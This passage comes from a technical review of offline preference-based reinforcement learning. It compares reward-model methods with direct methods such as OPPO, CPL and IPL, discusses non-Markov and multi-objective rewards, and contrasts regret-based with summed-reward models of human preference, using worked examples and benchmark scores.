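which is 4.6 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 2.9 for $\varepsilon = 0.05$. This accepts some bias in exchange for less overfitting, and the exchange should get worse as labels accumulate. Bai and colleagues did find that tasks with more labels did best with a smaller $\varepsilon$.

In the reinforcement-learning step, many algorithms estimate an action's value as its reward plus the estimated value of the best action that follows. Taking the best of several uncertain estimates favours those that happen to be too high, and a faulty reward makes such overestimates more common. On one task, earlier two-step methods overestimated the value of their own behaviour by 25% and 32%. STAR reduced the overestimate to 7% by making a second, cautious estimate from recorded transitions alone and keeping the policy close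 to the behaviour that estimate favours.

An experiment with 100 scripted labels on a cheetah-running task measured the effect of removing each component. The full method scored 714. It scored 609 without the bounded gap, 580 without the cautious values, and 492 without either. Removing the cautious values, which affect how the algorithm uses the reward, therefore lowered the score slightly more than removing the bounded gap, which affects how the reward is fitted.

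STAR averages 91.5 on the four locomotion datasets with human labels. DPPO averages 85.0 on the same four in An and colleagues' experiments. Bai and colleagues also report 90.3 for TD3+BC, an algorithm from the same family as STAR's, when trained on the true reward. Compared with that baseline, STAR shows no measurable loss from using a learned reward.

A similar loss appears when labels are abundant, so scarce labels cannot be the only problem. In *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning on Explicitly Constrained Policies*, Xu, Suresh and colleagues (2025) attribute it to actions that the recordings do not cover, where the reward model's estimates are unreliable. They first train a network to imitate the recorded behaviour, then train a policy to maximize the learned reward using only actions inside a small box around the imitator's action. The box rules out unfamiliar actions,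 which a KL penalty would only discourage.

The preprint version, *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Actions* (2024), reports tests on nine locomotion datasets with one million synthetic labels each. IQL averaged 81.2 on the true reward and 65.3 on the learned one, a drop of 16 points even with thousands of times as many labels as An and colleagues had. The constrained policy reached 74.4 with the same learned reward, recovering more than half of the loss without any change to the reward model. Without the constraint, the learned score and the true score sometimes moved in opposite directions during training, even with a KL penalty. The comparison favours the constrained method because it trains in the simulator, which DPPO and IQL are not allowed to do. The scores are also inflated because each comes from the best policy at any point in training, which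 a developer could not identify without the true reward.

Unreliable rewards can also mislead an algorithm that stays within the recorded data. Offline algorithms often splice the start of one trajectory to the end of another. According to *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), overestimated rewards make this splicing too optimistic and undermine the algorithm's built-in caution.

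Xu, Zhu and colleagues replace the fitted reward with the extreme solution from their proof, which gives +1 to every step of a chosen clip and −1 to every step of a rejected one. They then train on these rewards with an ordinary offline algorithm. With synthetic labels on nine locomotion datasets, this method averaged 65.2, against 56.2 for a fitted reward model and 85.0 for the true reward. Its score also fell less than the reward model's when they reduced the number of labels. The method can't score unlabelled clips, so it can use only the labelled ones and suits datasets in which most of the behaviour has labels.

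Its results follow the same pattern as DPPO's. On medium-expert data, agents trained on the binary labels average 99.9, and those trained on the true reward average 98.9. On medium-replay data, the averages are 41.7 and 77.4. Half of the medium-expert data comes from an expert, so knowing which clips won is nearly enough for the agent to find that half and copy it. Medium-replay data has no expert half, so the agent has to assemble good behaviour from steps scattered through clips that lost.

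## Replacing the scalar reward with a learned vector

A reward model scores each step with a single number, or scalar. An and colleagues doubted that a few hundred labels could set those numbers accurately. Kang, Shi and colleagues (2023) object to using a single number at all. The abstract of their paper, *Beyond Reward*, says that the scalar reward "is assumed to be an information bottleneck of the learning process". Their method, offline preference-guided policy optimization (OPPO), replaces the scalar with a learned vector, or list of numbers.

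They worry mainly about history-dependent tasks, where the value of an action depends on what the agent did earlier. But the article they cite in support is about tasks with several competing goals, a separate problem with different remedies. History dependence is the easier of the two problems to define precisely.

### A task that no per-step reward can express

Suppose a robot passes through two rooms and turns left or right in each, and the rater wants both turns to go the same way. The state records only which room the robot is in. A reward function is Markov if it depends only on the current step, so a Markov reward here consists of four numbers: $r_1(L)$ and $r_1(R)$ for the turns in the first room, and $r_2(L)$ and $r_2(R)$ for the turns in the second.

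For left-left to beat left-right, the rewards must satisfy

$$r_1(L) + r_2(L) > r_1(L) + r_2(R), \quad\text{so}\quad r_2(L) > r_2(R).$$

For right-right to beat right-left, they must satisfy

$$r_1(R) + r_2(R) > r_1(R) + r_2(L), \quad\text{so}\quad r_2(R) > r_2(L).$$

No choice of the four rewards can meet both conditions, and more labels won't help. If the rater compares each good trajectory with each bad one equally often, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when left and right earn the same reward in each room. The fitted model then gives each trajectory a 50% chance of being preferred in every comparison, so it retains no information from the labels, even though they are consistent with one another.

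The example resembles larger ones that Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) give in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. In one of these, an agent on a grid must keep moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Abel and colleagues consider three ways to define a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories. For each, they prove that some tasks have no Markov reward that captures them.

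They also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checked whether some reward would make exactly those policies optimal. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no such reward. But a random set of policies is an unusual task, so the experiment doesn't show how often people want something that a Markov reward cannot express. When the environment and the task are fully known, a linear program can find a suitable reward or show that none exists in polynomial time, but someone with a few hundred labels doesn't fully know either. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) goes beyond counterexamples and derives exact conditions for multi-objective tasks, risk-sensitive tasks, and "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could have done as well as what it did.

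The problem can remain even without a reward model. If we trained the robot with DPO, its implicit reward would be a sum of two log-probability ratios, one for each turn. If the policy's only input is the current room, there are again only four such ratios, and the same contradiction follows. The policy could do the task by always turning left, but the loss does not favor this behavior. Language models mostly avoid this problem because the policy and any reward model both take all the earlier text as input.

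### How OPPO works

OPPO has an encoder, a policy and an ideal vector. The encoder, a transformer network, turns a recorded trajectory $\tau$ into a vector $z$ of 16 numbers (8 for HalfCheetah). The policy receives $z$ and the robot's state, and is trained to reproduce the trajectory. This part of the training needs no labels. If the recorded robot stumbled, $z$ has to contain enough information for the policy to stumble in the same way.

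The labels enter through the ideal vector $z^*$, which is meant to represent a trajectory that the rater would prefer to any in the recording. Write $z^+$ for the vector of the chosen trajectory and $z^-$ for that of the rejected one. OPPO minimizes a triplet loss,

$$\max\big(\lVert z^* - z^+\rVert - \lVert z^* - z^-\rVert + m,\; 0\big),$$

with the margin $m$ set to 1. If the chosen trajectory lies 2.0 from $z^*$ and the rejected one 2.5, the loss is 0.5. It reaches zero once the rejected trajectory is at least one unit farther away than the chosen one. Training moves $z^*$ toward chosen trajectories and away from rejected ones, and it also adjusts the encoder, so the trajectories themselves shift position. A further penalty restrains the length of the encoder's vectors. Otherwise the encoder could satisfy the margin just by stretching the whole space.

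Once training is over, OPPO gives the policy $z^*$ and lets it act. Kang and colleagues describe this as learning the policy without a separate reward function, and the policy does receive a vector where other methods would supply a reward. The labels still pass through a scalar, however. OPPO ranks trajectories by

$$s(\tau) = -\lVert z^* - z(\tau)\rVert,$$

which is one number per trajectory. What it drops is the requirement that this number be a sum over steps. The encoder reads both turns together, so it can place left-left and right-right near $z^*$ and solve the two-room task. It has no way to represent the raters in the earlier worked example who choose in a circle, because distances from a single point always produce a ranking.

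A per-step reward assigns 1,000 numbers to a 1,000-step trajectory, while OPPO summarizes a trajectory in a vector $z$ of 16 numbers, so $z$ can't obviously hold more information than a scalar reward.

### OPPO against the true reward

Kang and colleagues tested OPPO on nine D4RL locomotion datasets, using scripted labels. Their most useful comparison is with Decision Transformer, because OPPO's policy has a similar architecture. Decision Transformer learns to predict the next action from the recent past and the total reward still to come. The user specifies a high total to get good behaviour. The table shows each robot's normalized scores summed over its three datasets.

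| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPPO | 283.2 | 261.7 | 172.8 | 717.7 |
| Decision Transformer, true reward | 275.4 | 269.7 | 169.4 | 714.5 |
| Decision Transformer, learned reward | 241.4 | 271.2 | 170.4 | 683.0 |

With the true reward, Decision Transformer comes within 3.2 points of OPPO, a difference well within the noise. The true reward is a scalar, so using a scalar loses almost no performance here. This is unsurprising because the benchmark defines good behaviour by a reward for each step, so it contains no history-dependent goals that a scalar could fail to represent.

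The learned reward scores 31.5 points lower in total than the true reward. It scores 34.0 points lower on the Hopper tasks and slightly higher on the other two robots. Each Hopper score is an average over three training runs, and the published spreads for two of the three datasets are 27.3 and 22.2 points. If those spreads are standard deviations, the Hopper loss is 34 ± 21, so chance could explain much of it.

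Another possible cause is that Kang and colleagues gave the agent with the learned reward the same target return that the original Decision Transformer work had used with the true reward. Preference labels determine only differences in reward, so the same target may correspond to a different standard of behaviour unless someone rescales the learned rewards to match.

Kang and colleagues also tested OPPO against IQL on four locomotion datasets, using human labels from the Preference Transformer project. OPPO totals 382.2, while IQL totals 337.5 with the true reward and 334.9 with the one Preference Transformer learned. IQL scores less than 3 points lower with the learned reward, so avoiding reward errors can explain only a small part of OPPO's 47-point lead. Most of that lead, 38.8 points, comes from one dataset, Hopper medium-expert, where IQL's results with the true reward have a spread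 of 41.5. They also quote IQL's originally published scores, which total 369.7 on these four datasets and would cut OPPO's lead over IQL with the true reward from 45 points to 12.5.

The robot-arm results are stronger evidence for OPPO. People had operated the arm by remote control to lift a cube or move a can, and other people labelled the recordings. On data from a single proficient operator, OPPO roughly matches IQL with the true reward. On data from several operators of varying skill, OPPO scores 98.7 to IQL's 86.8 on lifting the cube and 86.7 to IQL's 56.3 on moving the can. One plausible explanation is that $z$ lets the policy imitate one operator at a time, whereas a policy without $z$ has to blend their styles. If so, the vector's advantage comes from describing the recordings better, and it would help even if the reward were known exactly.

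In an ablation that tests the bottleneck more directly, Kang and colleagues let the labels move $z^*$ but not adjust the encoder. The total for the three medium-replay datasets fell from 200.4 to 184.2, and the total for all nine fell from 717.7 to 679.8. The labels could then affect the robot's behaviour only by choosing the 8 or 16 numbers in $z^*$, far fewer than the weights of a reward network. Even so, the total was within 4 points of Decision Transformer's with a learned reward, so the small size of $z^*$ does not seem to limit performance much on these tasks.

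The search for $z^*$ matters more. When Kang and colleagues instead gave the policy the vector of the best recorded trajectory, the total dropped to 581.9. But $z^*$ does not always end up where the theory predicts. On the Walker2d medium-replay data, it lies closer to about 93% of the recorded trajectories than to an expert trajectory. OPPO also trails Decision Transformer with the true reward by the widest margin on this dataset.

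OPPO's main results used 50,000 labels per dataset, hundreds of times as many as DPPO had. With fewer labels, the summed Hopper score fell from 283.1 to 254.2 for 1,000 labels and 250.9 for 500. Kang and colleagues call this robust, but while the medium-expert score hardly changed, the medium-replay score fell from 88.9 to 60.4 with 1,000 labels. They did not test a learned reward at the smaller sizes, so their results don't show whether a vector makes better use of scarce labels. The effect of label count is also unclear because OPPO scored 93.1 on the same medium-replay data with at most 500 human labels from Preference Transformer's collection, more than it scored with 50,000 scripted labels.

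### Giving the reward a memory

A two-step method can also handle history by letting the reward depend on it, as Preference Transformer does. In the two-room task, a reward of 1 for a second turn that matches the first, and 0 otherwise, expresses the goal exactly. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) also scores each moment of a robot's task using everything the robot observed before it, then adds up the scores. The comparison between OPPO and Preference Transformer is therefore between a vector and a scalar reward that already depends on history.

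The policy-learning step needs the same memory. A standard offline algorithm such as IQL would estimate the value of an action from the current room alone. In the second room, turning left earns 1 after a left turn and 0 after a right turn, so if the recordings contain all four pairs of turns equally often, its estimated value is 0.5. Turning right also averages 0.5, so the learner cannot tell which turn is better, even though the reward model has captured the goal perfectly. Combining a history-dependent reward with a memoryless learner can thus lose information, and a before-and-after check of the reward model would not detect the loss.

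Abel and colleagues also caution that the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. With 20 rooms, a Markov reward has 40 numbers to set, while a fully history-dependent reward has over a million sequences of turns to distinguish. A network can generalize across similar histories, but it has to learn from the labels which differences matter. If a designer knows which part of the history matters, adding just that to the state is much easier. For example, once the state in the second room includes the direction of the first turn, a Markov reward is enough.

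Theorists have recently begun to study such problems in general. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a setting in which both the reward and the next observation depend on the entire past, and compares policies with the best one that can use all of that past. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) works from preferences without assuming a reward function. It compares policies with history-dependent ones and proves that, in its setting, a policy that uses only the current state can still be optimal. So a goal that no reward expresses does not always require a policy with memory, as with the robot that always turns left.

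### Several goals

The broader argument about scalars concerns competing goals. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh et al., 2021) proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities can arise from maximizing reward, and that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives. It distinguishes this proposal from the older "reward hypothesis", which holds that rewards can represent all goals. Reward models depend on the reward hypothesis. The two-room task does not refute even the broad form of that hypothesis, because Silver and colleagues let the environment's signals depend on the whole history. Satinder Singh and Doina Precup, who co-wrote the paper, also worked on the proof that Markov rewards are insufficient.

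Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that maximizing a weighted sum cannot produce every reasonable compromise. For example, suppose one driving policy scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, another scores 0 for speed and 10 for safety, and a third scores 4 for both. With a weight of $w$ on speed and $1-w$ on safety, the balanced policy always scores 4, while the better of the other two scores at least 5. No weight makes the balanced policy best, although a passenger who judges each policy by its lower score would choose it.

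The other example is a lexicographic preference, in which safety always comes first and speed only breaks ties. No scalar can represent this preference when both quantities vary continuously, but in practice a scalar often works. For example, if speed ranges from 0 to 10 and safety is measured by the number of collisions, a reward equal to speed minus 11 times the number of collisions always gives the right order.

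These objections apply more to weighted sums than to scalars in general. The passenger's rule, "take the lower of the two scores", also yields a single number for each trip, and a reward model that scores whole trips could learn it. A vector has a clearer advantage when the goal changes later. Vamplew and colleagues point out that an agent that keeps its objectives separate can adapt quickly to a new trade-off between them. A reward model that has learned only the passenger's overall score gives 4 both to a trip with scores of 4 and 9 and to one with scores of 9 and 4, and nobody can recover the separate scores from that number.

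However, an overall preference label usually merges the objectives into one judgment, so a vector reward needs more informative labels. Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) note in *LEMUR* that a label constrains only one weighted combination of the objectives. If every label uses the same weights, the data leave all other directions undetermined. Their system varies the weights from query to query and gives the reward model the weights used for each label.

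Torne and colleagues ask raters for the missing information directly. The raters watch two full attempts at a task such as folding shorts or setting a table, name the qualities that matter in their own words, and say which attempt is better on each. A single reward model takes the name of a quality as an extra input, so what it learns about "fast" can also apply to "speed". The policy then receives a score for every quality and learns to reproduce behaviour with those scores. In one simulated task, the recordings show a robot placing a nut quickly on the left peg or slowly on the right one, and the desired behaviour is to place it quickly on the right. Because speed and position have separate scores, a user can request that combination.

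Across four real and two simulated tasks, Torne and colleagues report a gain of 38 percentage points over methods that use sparse rewards or ordinary binary preferences. Their raters also supply more information, since a pair judged on five qualities carries up to five bits, compared with one for an overall verdict. The gain therefore reflects both the richer labels and a reward that keeps them separate. The method still trains a reward model first, so the result is not evidence for leaving one out.

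The experiments by Adikari and colleagues come closer to comparing a vector with a scalar. Two scripted teachers judge the same simulated robot, one preferring speed and the other low effort. LEMUR fits a reward model to each teacher's labels and trains six policies with different trade-offs between the two. On all four tasks, LEMUR came closest to matching an agent trained on the true rewards. An agent trained on one reward model fitted to the pooled labels made almost no progress.

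The scoring favours LEMUR, because each teacher's score comes from whichever of LEMUR's six policies is best for that teacher, while the pooled method has only one policy. Another baseline learned a separate reward for each teacher and averaged them only when training its policy, and its results were just as flat. Its reward models had kept the information about each teacher, but averaging them discarded it.

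A fairer comparison is with the method from *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which also learns a vector reward and had six policies. On a measure of how much of the range of trade-offs the policies cover, LEMUR scored about 60% higher on Hopper, and the two methods were within one standard deviation of each other on the other three tasks. In a small trial with human labels, LEMUR's own developers acted as the teachers, each giving 200 judgements in under half an hour. One teacher's labels produced long, bounding strides, and the other's produced a low crouch.

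Raters could also express a conflict between goals by declining to choose. Christiano and colleagues removed such pairs from the data. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, treat "incomparable" as a fourth possible answer, alongside the two preferences and a tie. For two objectives, let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be the first trajectory's advantage on each. Their model gives the four answers the scores

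$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\delta_1+\delta_2), \qquad -\tfrac{1}{2}(\delta_1+\delta_2), \qquad \alpha, \qquad \tfrac{\gamma}{\sqrt 2}\,|\delta_1-\delta_2| + \beta$$

for preferring the first, preferring the second, a tie and incomparability, and makes each answer's probability proportional to the exponential of its score. Set $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 1$. A trajectory that is 3 points better on both objectives wins 84% of the time. One that is 4 points better on the first objective and 4 worse on the second is incomparable 98% of the time. A scalar model would see a total difference of zero in the second case and predict a coin toss.

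Allowing annotators to call two trajectories incomparable makes fitting harder. With a single score per trajectory, the Bradley–Terry loss is convex in the difference between scores. Drago and colleagues prove that no model with two or more objectives can behave sensibly at the extremes and have a convex loss for all four answers. Swapping two incomparable trajectories leaves them incomparable, so the loss for that answer must be low at opposite ends of the scale and higher in the middle, where a tie is more likely. Their error bound therefore includes a term that does not vanish as data accumulates.

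For language models, *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses vectors to represent cyclic preferences, where A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Neither a scalar reward nor OPPO's distance to $z^*$ can express such a cycle. The preference model gives each answer several pairs of coordinates and compares two answers by their relative positions. In the simplest case, A, B and C lie at equal intervals around a circle of radius 1, and the score of one answer against another is the sine of the angle between them. A then scores 0.87 against B, as does B against C and C against A, and the logistic rule converts each score to a 70% chance of winning. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy on these comparisons, so the method still learns a model before training the policy, but replaces the scalar reward passed between the two steps.

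## Rewards fitted to the wrong model of human choice

A reward model can also go wrong because its training method makes a false assumption about what the raters compared. The standard formula assumes that they compare the sum of the rewards in each segment. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue that people instead compare regret, which is how far each segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. If they are right, a method that assumes summed reward fits its scores using the wrong model of how raters choose. A direct method can make the same assumption, so the mistake isn't specific to reward models.

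### Summed reward and regret

The optimal value $V^*(s)$ is the highest total reward an agent can expect from state $s$ onward, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the highest it can expect if it first takes action $a$ there. The summed-reward model applies the Bradley–Terry model to the segments' total rewards, $R_1$ and $R_2$, which gives $P(1 \succ 2) = \sigma(R_1 - R_2)$.

The regret model keeps the logistic rule and changes what goes into it:

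$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big], \qquad P(1 \succ 2) = \sigma(\text{regret}_2 - \text{regret}_1).$$

The difference $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$ is the optimal advantage. It is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one, so regret is the sum of the advantages with the sign flipped. If actions have certain outcomes, the values of the states in the middle cancel, which leaves

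$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big[\sum r + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big].$$

Regret therefore includes the summed reward, and also counts how promising the agent's position was at the start and at the end.

An agent in a corridor receives a reward of $-1$ for each step, and the task ends when it reaches a goal on the right. From $d$ steps away, its total reward is at most $-d$. Two clips start 5 steps from the goal. The agent takes two steps right in one clip and two steps left in the other.

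| Clip | Sum of rewards | Best total from the start | Best total from the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps right | −2 | −5 | −3 | 0 |
| Two steps left | −2 | −5 | −7 | 4 |

The summed-reward model gives each clip a 50% chance of being preferred, while the regret model gives the clip that moves toward the goal a 98% chance. Many tasks have this structure. In chess or football, for example, almost every clip from the middle of a game earns the same reward, yet people can often tell good play from bad.

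The models can also rank clips in opposite orders. Knox and colleagues describe one clip of a car speeding toward a brick wall, which ends just before the impact, and another of a car that escapes a crash with a scrape. The scrape lowers the second clip's reward, but the first clip ends before any penalty for the crash, so summed reward ranks the first clip higher.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) explains that the two models agree when both segments start in the same state, have deterministic outcomes and run to the end of the task. Two answers to the same prompt in a one-turn exchange meet these conditions. The difference between the models matters more for multi-turn conversations and for clips of robots, which usually start in different places and stop before the task ends.

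### What perfect raters could reveal

Knox and colleagues also consider what could be learned from unlimited labels if the raters followed each model exactly. Suppose each step in the corridor earned 1 point instead of losing 1. Under the summed-reward model, every preference between equally long clips would stay the same, since the change adds the same amount to both. But the agent should now avoid the goal forever instead of hurrying to it. No learner could use these labels to tell the two tasks apart, with or without a reward model. Labels based on regret would differ between the tasks, and Knox and colleagues prove that enough of them determine a reward function with the right optimal policies.

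Their proof also covers tasks with random outcomes. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a gamble has even odds of winning $w$ points or losing 10. Raters who compare rewards without error rank the win above the safe action and the safe action above the loss, whether $w$ is 9 or 11. The gamble is worth taking only if $w$ is more than 10, so one can't tell from these rankings whether to take it. Raters who judge by regret would prefer the gamble to the safe action at $w = 11$, even in a clip where the gamble lost.

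The regret model, however, requires more of people. They must recognize the best decision and disregard luck, and a rater who favors buying a lottery ticket because it won does neither.

### A human study with a delivery van

To find out which model better describes real choices, Knox and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to compare clips of a van moving on a ten-by-ten grid. The van earned 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. It lost 1 point for each move on plain road and 2 on brick, and it gained an extra point at a coin or lost one at a roadblock. The instructions presented these points as dollars. Participants drove the van themselves, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. Knox and colleagues removed people who failed a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812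 preferences from 50 people.

They then predicted the choices from the true reward with each formula, fitting only an overall scale. The cross-entropy loss on held-out labels was 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Neither formula predicts well, since even a loss of 0.57 means giving the chosen option a probability of about 57% on (geometric) average.

This comparison isolates the model of human choice, since Knox and colleagues knew the true reward and trained no policy. When the two sums differed by a fixed 1 or 2 points, people still tended to favour the clip that improved the van's prospects more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. This is good evidence that raters care about where a clip leads, but weaker evidence that they compute regret, because a rater who added a rough bonus for progress would produce a similar correlation. The grid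 also had no chance events, so the study could not test whether people overlook luck.

Knox and colleagues next used each formula to fit reward functions to the human labels, then computed the best policy for each reward function. Again, the two methods differed only in the assumed model of choice. With 18 to 91 labels, the regret formula produced near-optimal policies more often. With about 180 or more, both formulas always did, though the regret formula usually scored slightly higher.

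The figures for summed reward include a second batch of labels that Knox and colleagues gathered specifically to help it. Without that batch, its policies did worse than choosing actions at random.

### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why the wrong formula works surprisingly well. The summed-reward and regret models both add up some quantity over the steps of each segment and apply the logistic rule to the difference. An algorithm built for summed reward will therefore fit whatever per-step quantity the raters added up. If they judge by regret, that quantity is the optimal advantage, which the developer then mistakes for a reward.

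In the corridor, the true reward is −1 for a step in either direction. A learner given regret-based labels would instead learn a reward of 0 for a step right and −2 for a step left. An agent that maximizes this learned reward still goes right, which is the best policy under the true reward. The same is true whenever the best action in every state scores exactly 0, because no plan can then earn more than 0, and an agent earns 0 only by taking a best action every time.

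The mistaken reward can even make learning easier, because each action's score already shows whether the action was right, so the agent does not have to wait for the consequences. In 100 small grid tasks, Q-learning, a standard algorithm, needed less experience with the learned advantage than with the true reward.

A learner can add a constant $c$ to every step's score without changing any preference between equally long clips, but the constant can change how the agent behaves. With $c = 0.5$, a step right scores 0.5 and a step left scores −1.5. Walking back and forth loses a point per round trip, so the agent still heads for the goal. With $c = 1.5$, the scores are 1.5 and −0.5, and each round trip earns a point, so the agent can collect points forever and will never finish. In a task that ought to continue, such as a patrol, scores that are too low push the agent to end the episode early.

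Knox and colleagues reduce the problem by letting clips continue past the end of the task, with the score fixed at 0 for every step after it. Suppose one clip shows a step right into the goal and then a step of waiting there, while another shows two steps right elsewhere in the corridor. Both have zero regret, so raters choose each half the time. The scores total $c$ in the first clip and $2c$ in the second, so a learner can match the 50% split only if $c = 0$. With limited labels, this method moves the constant toward zero but doesn't eliminate it.

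Knox and colleagues tested how often the mistake matters. They learned one function from the same labels and gave it to two agents. One treated it as a reward and planned ahead to maximize the total. The other took the highest-scoring action in each state, a choice that doesn't change if a constant is added to every score. Across 1,080 runs on 90 small grids, the two agents performed differently in only 75. In 73 of those, the researchers had correctly predicted the better agent from whether the task should end and whether the agent could gain by going in circles.

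Even when the assumption about raters is wrong, the resulting policy is usually the same. But it sometimes fails, and a developer would struggle to foresee when, because nobody has worked out when the constant will be too high or too low. Knox and colleagues warn against trusting the summed-reward model for this reason.

They also apply the argument to chatbots. Developers usually train a chatbot to maximize the score of its next answer and ignore later turns in the conversation. The same training is short-sighted if the score is a reward, but correct if raters judge by regret, because the score is then an advantage and already accounts for later turns.

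### Contrastive Preference Learning

If the labels contain the advantage, a learner can skip the reward and derive the policy directly from the advantage. When each state has only a few actions, it can compare their advantages. Searching for the best action is harder for a robot arm with continuous movements, and an advantage function also has to satisfy constraints that an ordinary network doesn't enforce. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, including Knox, 2023) avoids both problems by making the policy itself represent the advantage.

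Their derivation gives the agent a bonus, weighted by $\alpha$, for keeping its actions varied. (The bonus is the entropy of the policy.) With this bonus included in $Q^*$ and $V^*$, the best policy chooses each action in proportion to $e^{Q^*(s,a)/\alpha}$, and $V^*(s)$ equals $\alpha$ times the logarithm of the normalizing sum. Dividing by that sum gives

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = e^{(Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s))/\alpha} = e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s).$$

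Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) substitutes this into the regret model and puts a trainable policy in place of the optimal one. Its loss for a labelled pair is

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\sum_{\text{chosen}} \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) - \sum_{\text{rejected}} \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later steps count for less. Suppose $\alpha = \gamma = 1$ and each clip has two steps. If the policy gives the chosen clip's actions probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, and the rejected clip's actions 0.3 and 0.2, the products are 0.30 and 0.06. The predicted chance of the rater's choice is $0.30/0.36$, or 83%, and the loss is 0.18.

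The policy's action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, which rules out the stray constant that could keep the corridor agent walking forever. Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL finds the optimal policy if labels are unlimited and raters follow the regret model. They also show that DPO is the special case of CPL in which every segment is one step long and both segments start from the same state.

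Limited labels cause a different problem, because very different policies can fit them equally well. Suppose a state allows three actions and raters compare only the first two, preferring each equally often. A policy that chooses the three actions with probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% fits the labels perfectly. So does one with probabilities of 10%, 10% and 80%, although no label supports the third action. To address this, CPL uses DPPO's regularizer $\lambda$, which shrinks the rejected clip's term in the loss.

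### The evidence for CPL

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six robot-arm tasks from MetaWorld, a simulated benchmark. The recordings came from policies that succeeded about half the time, and each segment lasted 64 steps. To label the segments, the team trained a separate agent to 100% success and used its value estimates to calculate regret. P-IQL, the two-step method used for comparison, fitted a reward under the summed-reward model and then ran IQL on it.

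CPL beat every other method tested on five of the six tasks when the policies received the robot's state directly, with 20,000 segments and 10,000 comparisons. With camera images and the same number of comparisons, CPL and P-IQL did about equally well on most tasks. CPL gained more from a smaller set of 2,500 segments in which every segment was compared with every other. On that set, with images, it beat P-IQL on four tasks and tied on one. CPL also trained in 10.2 hours, compared with 16.5 for P-IQL, and used 2.1 million network weights, compared with 9.6 million.

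These results don't show whether people judge by regret, because the labels were generated from the regret model. The wrong model of choice may not have hurt P-IQL much, since Hejna and colleagues prove that its learned reward, if free of error, would have the same optimal policy as the true one. Most of CPL's lead probably comes from avoiding the errors of fitting a reward and estimating long-run values from it. Some may come from tuning, which was done with 2 comparisons per segment. On a door-opening task, P-IQL's reward network fitted its labels almost perfectly in that setting but less well with 16 comparisons per segment.

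The results with human labels are less favourable. Hejna and colleagues used the Preference Transformer project's labels for four D4RL locomotion datasets, with 100 or 500 labels each. The averages are calculated from the published scores.

| Dataset | P-IQL | Preference Transformer with IQL | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d medium-expert | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
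| Hopper medium-expert | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |
| Average | 80.1 | 88.1 | 84.8 |

CPL beats the ordinary two-step method on average but loses to Preference Transformer. On the Walker2d replay data, it trails both by more than 20 points. Hejna and colleagues suspect that these labels don't follow the regret model, since one person produced them using rules planned in advance. That may be part of the explanation, but DPPO, which makes no assumption about regret, also did much worse on replay data than on medium-expert data.

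For this test, Hejna and colleagues reused DPPO's code, including its preference predictor, but changed the loss and made the policy probabilistic. CPL averaged 84.8 across the four datasets, while the DPPO scores published by An and colleagues average 85.0 on the same datasets. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because An and colleagues used fewer labels on the Walker2d replay data. Still, replacing a simple distance between actions with a loss derived from regret made no visible difference with human labels.

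### Removing only the reward network

Arguments for CPL often claim both that summed reward is a poor model of how people choose and that the reinforcement-learning step is computationally difficult. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025), which builds on CPL, makes both claims. The first is no reason to drop the reward model, because rewards can also be fitted under the regret model, as the delivery study did in the usual two steps. Measuring the effect of the reward network requires removing it without changing the model of choice.

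Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, come close to doing that. Their method (IPL) keeps the summed-reward model and the IQL algorithm. It trains a Q-function, the network that estimates the long-run value of each action, and recovers the reward by subtraction:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. In the corridor, with $\gamma = 1$, a step right from 5 squares away has value −5 and leads to a state worth −4, so its reward is −1. A step left has value −7 and leads to a state worth −6, so its reward is also −1. For a fixed policy, each reward function corresponds to exactly one Q-function, and a network that stores one has no need to store the other.

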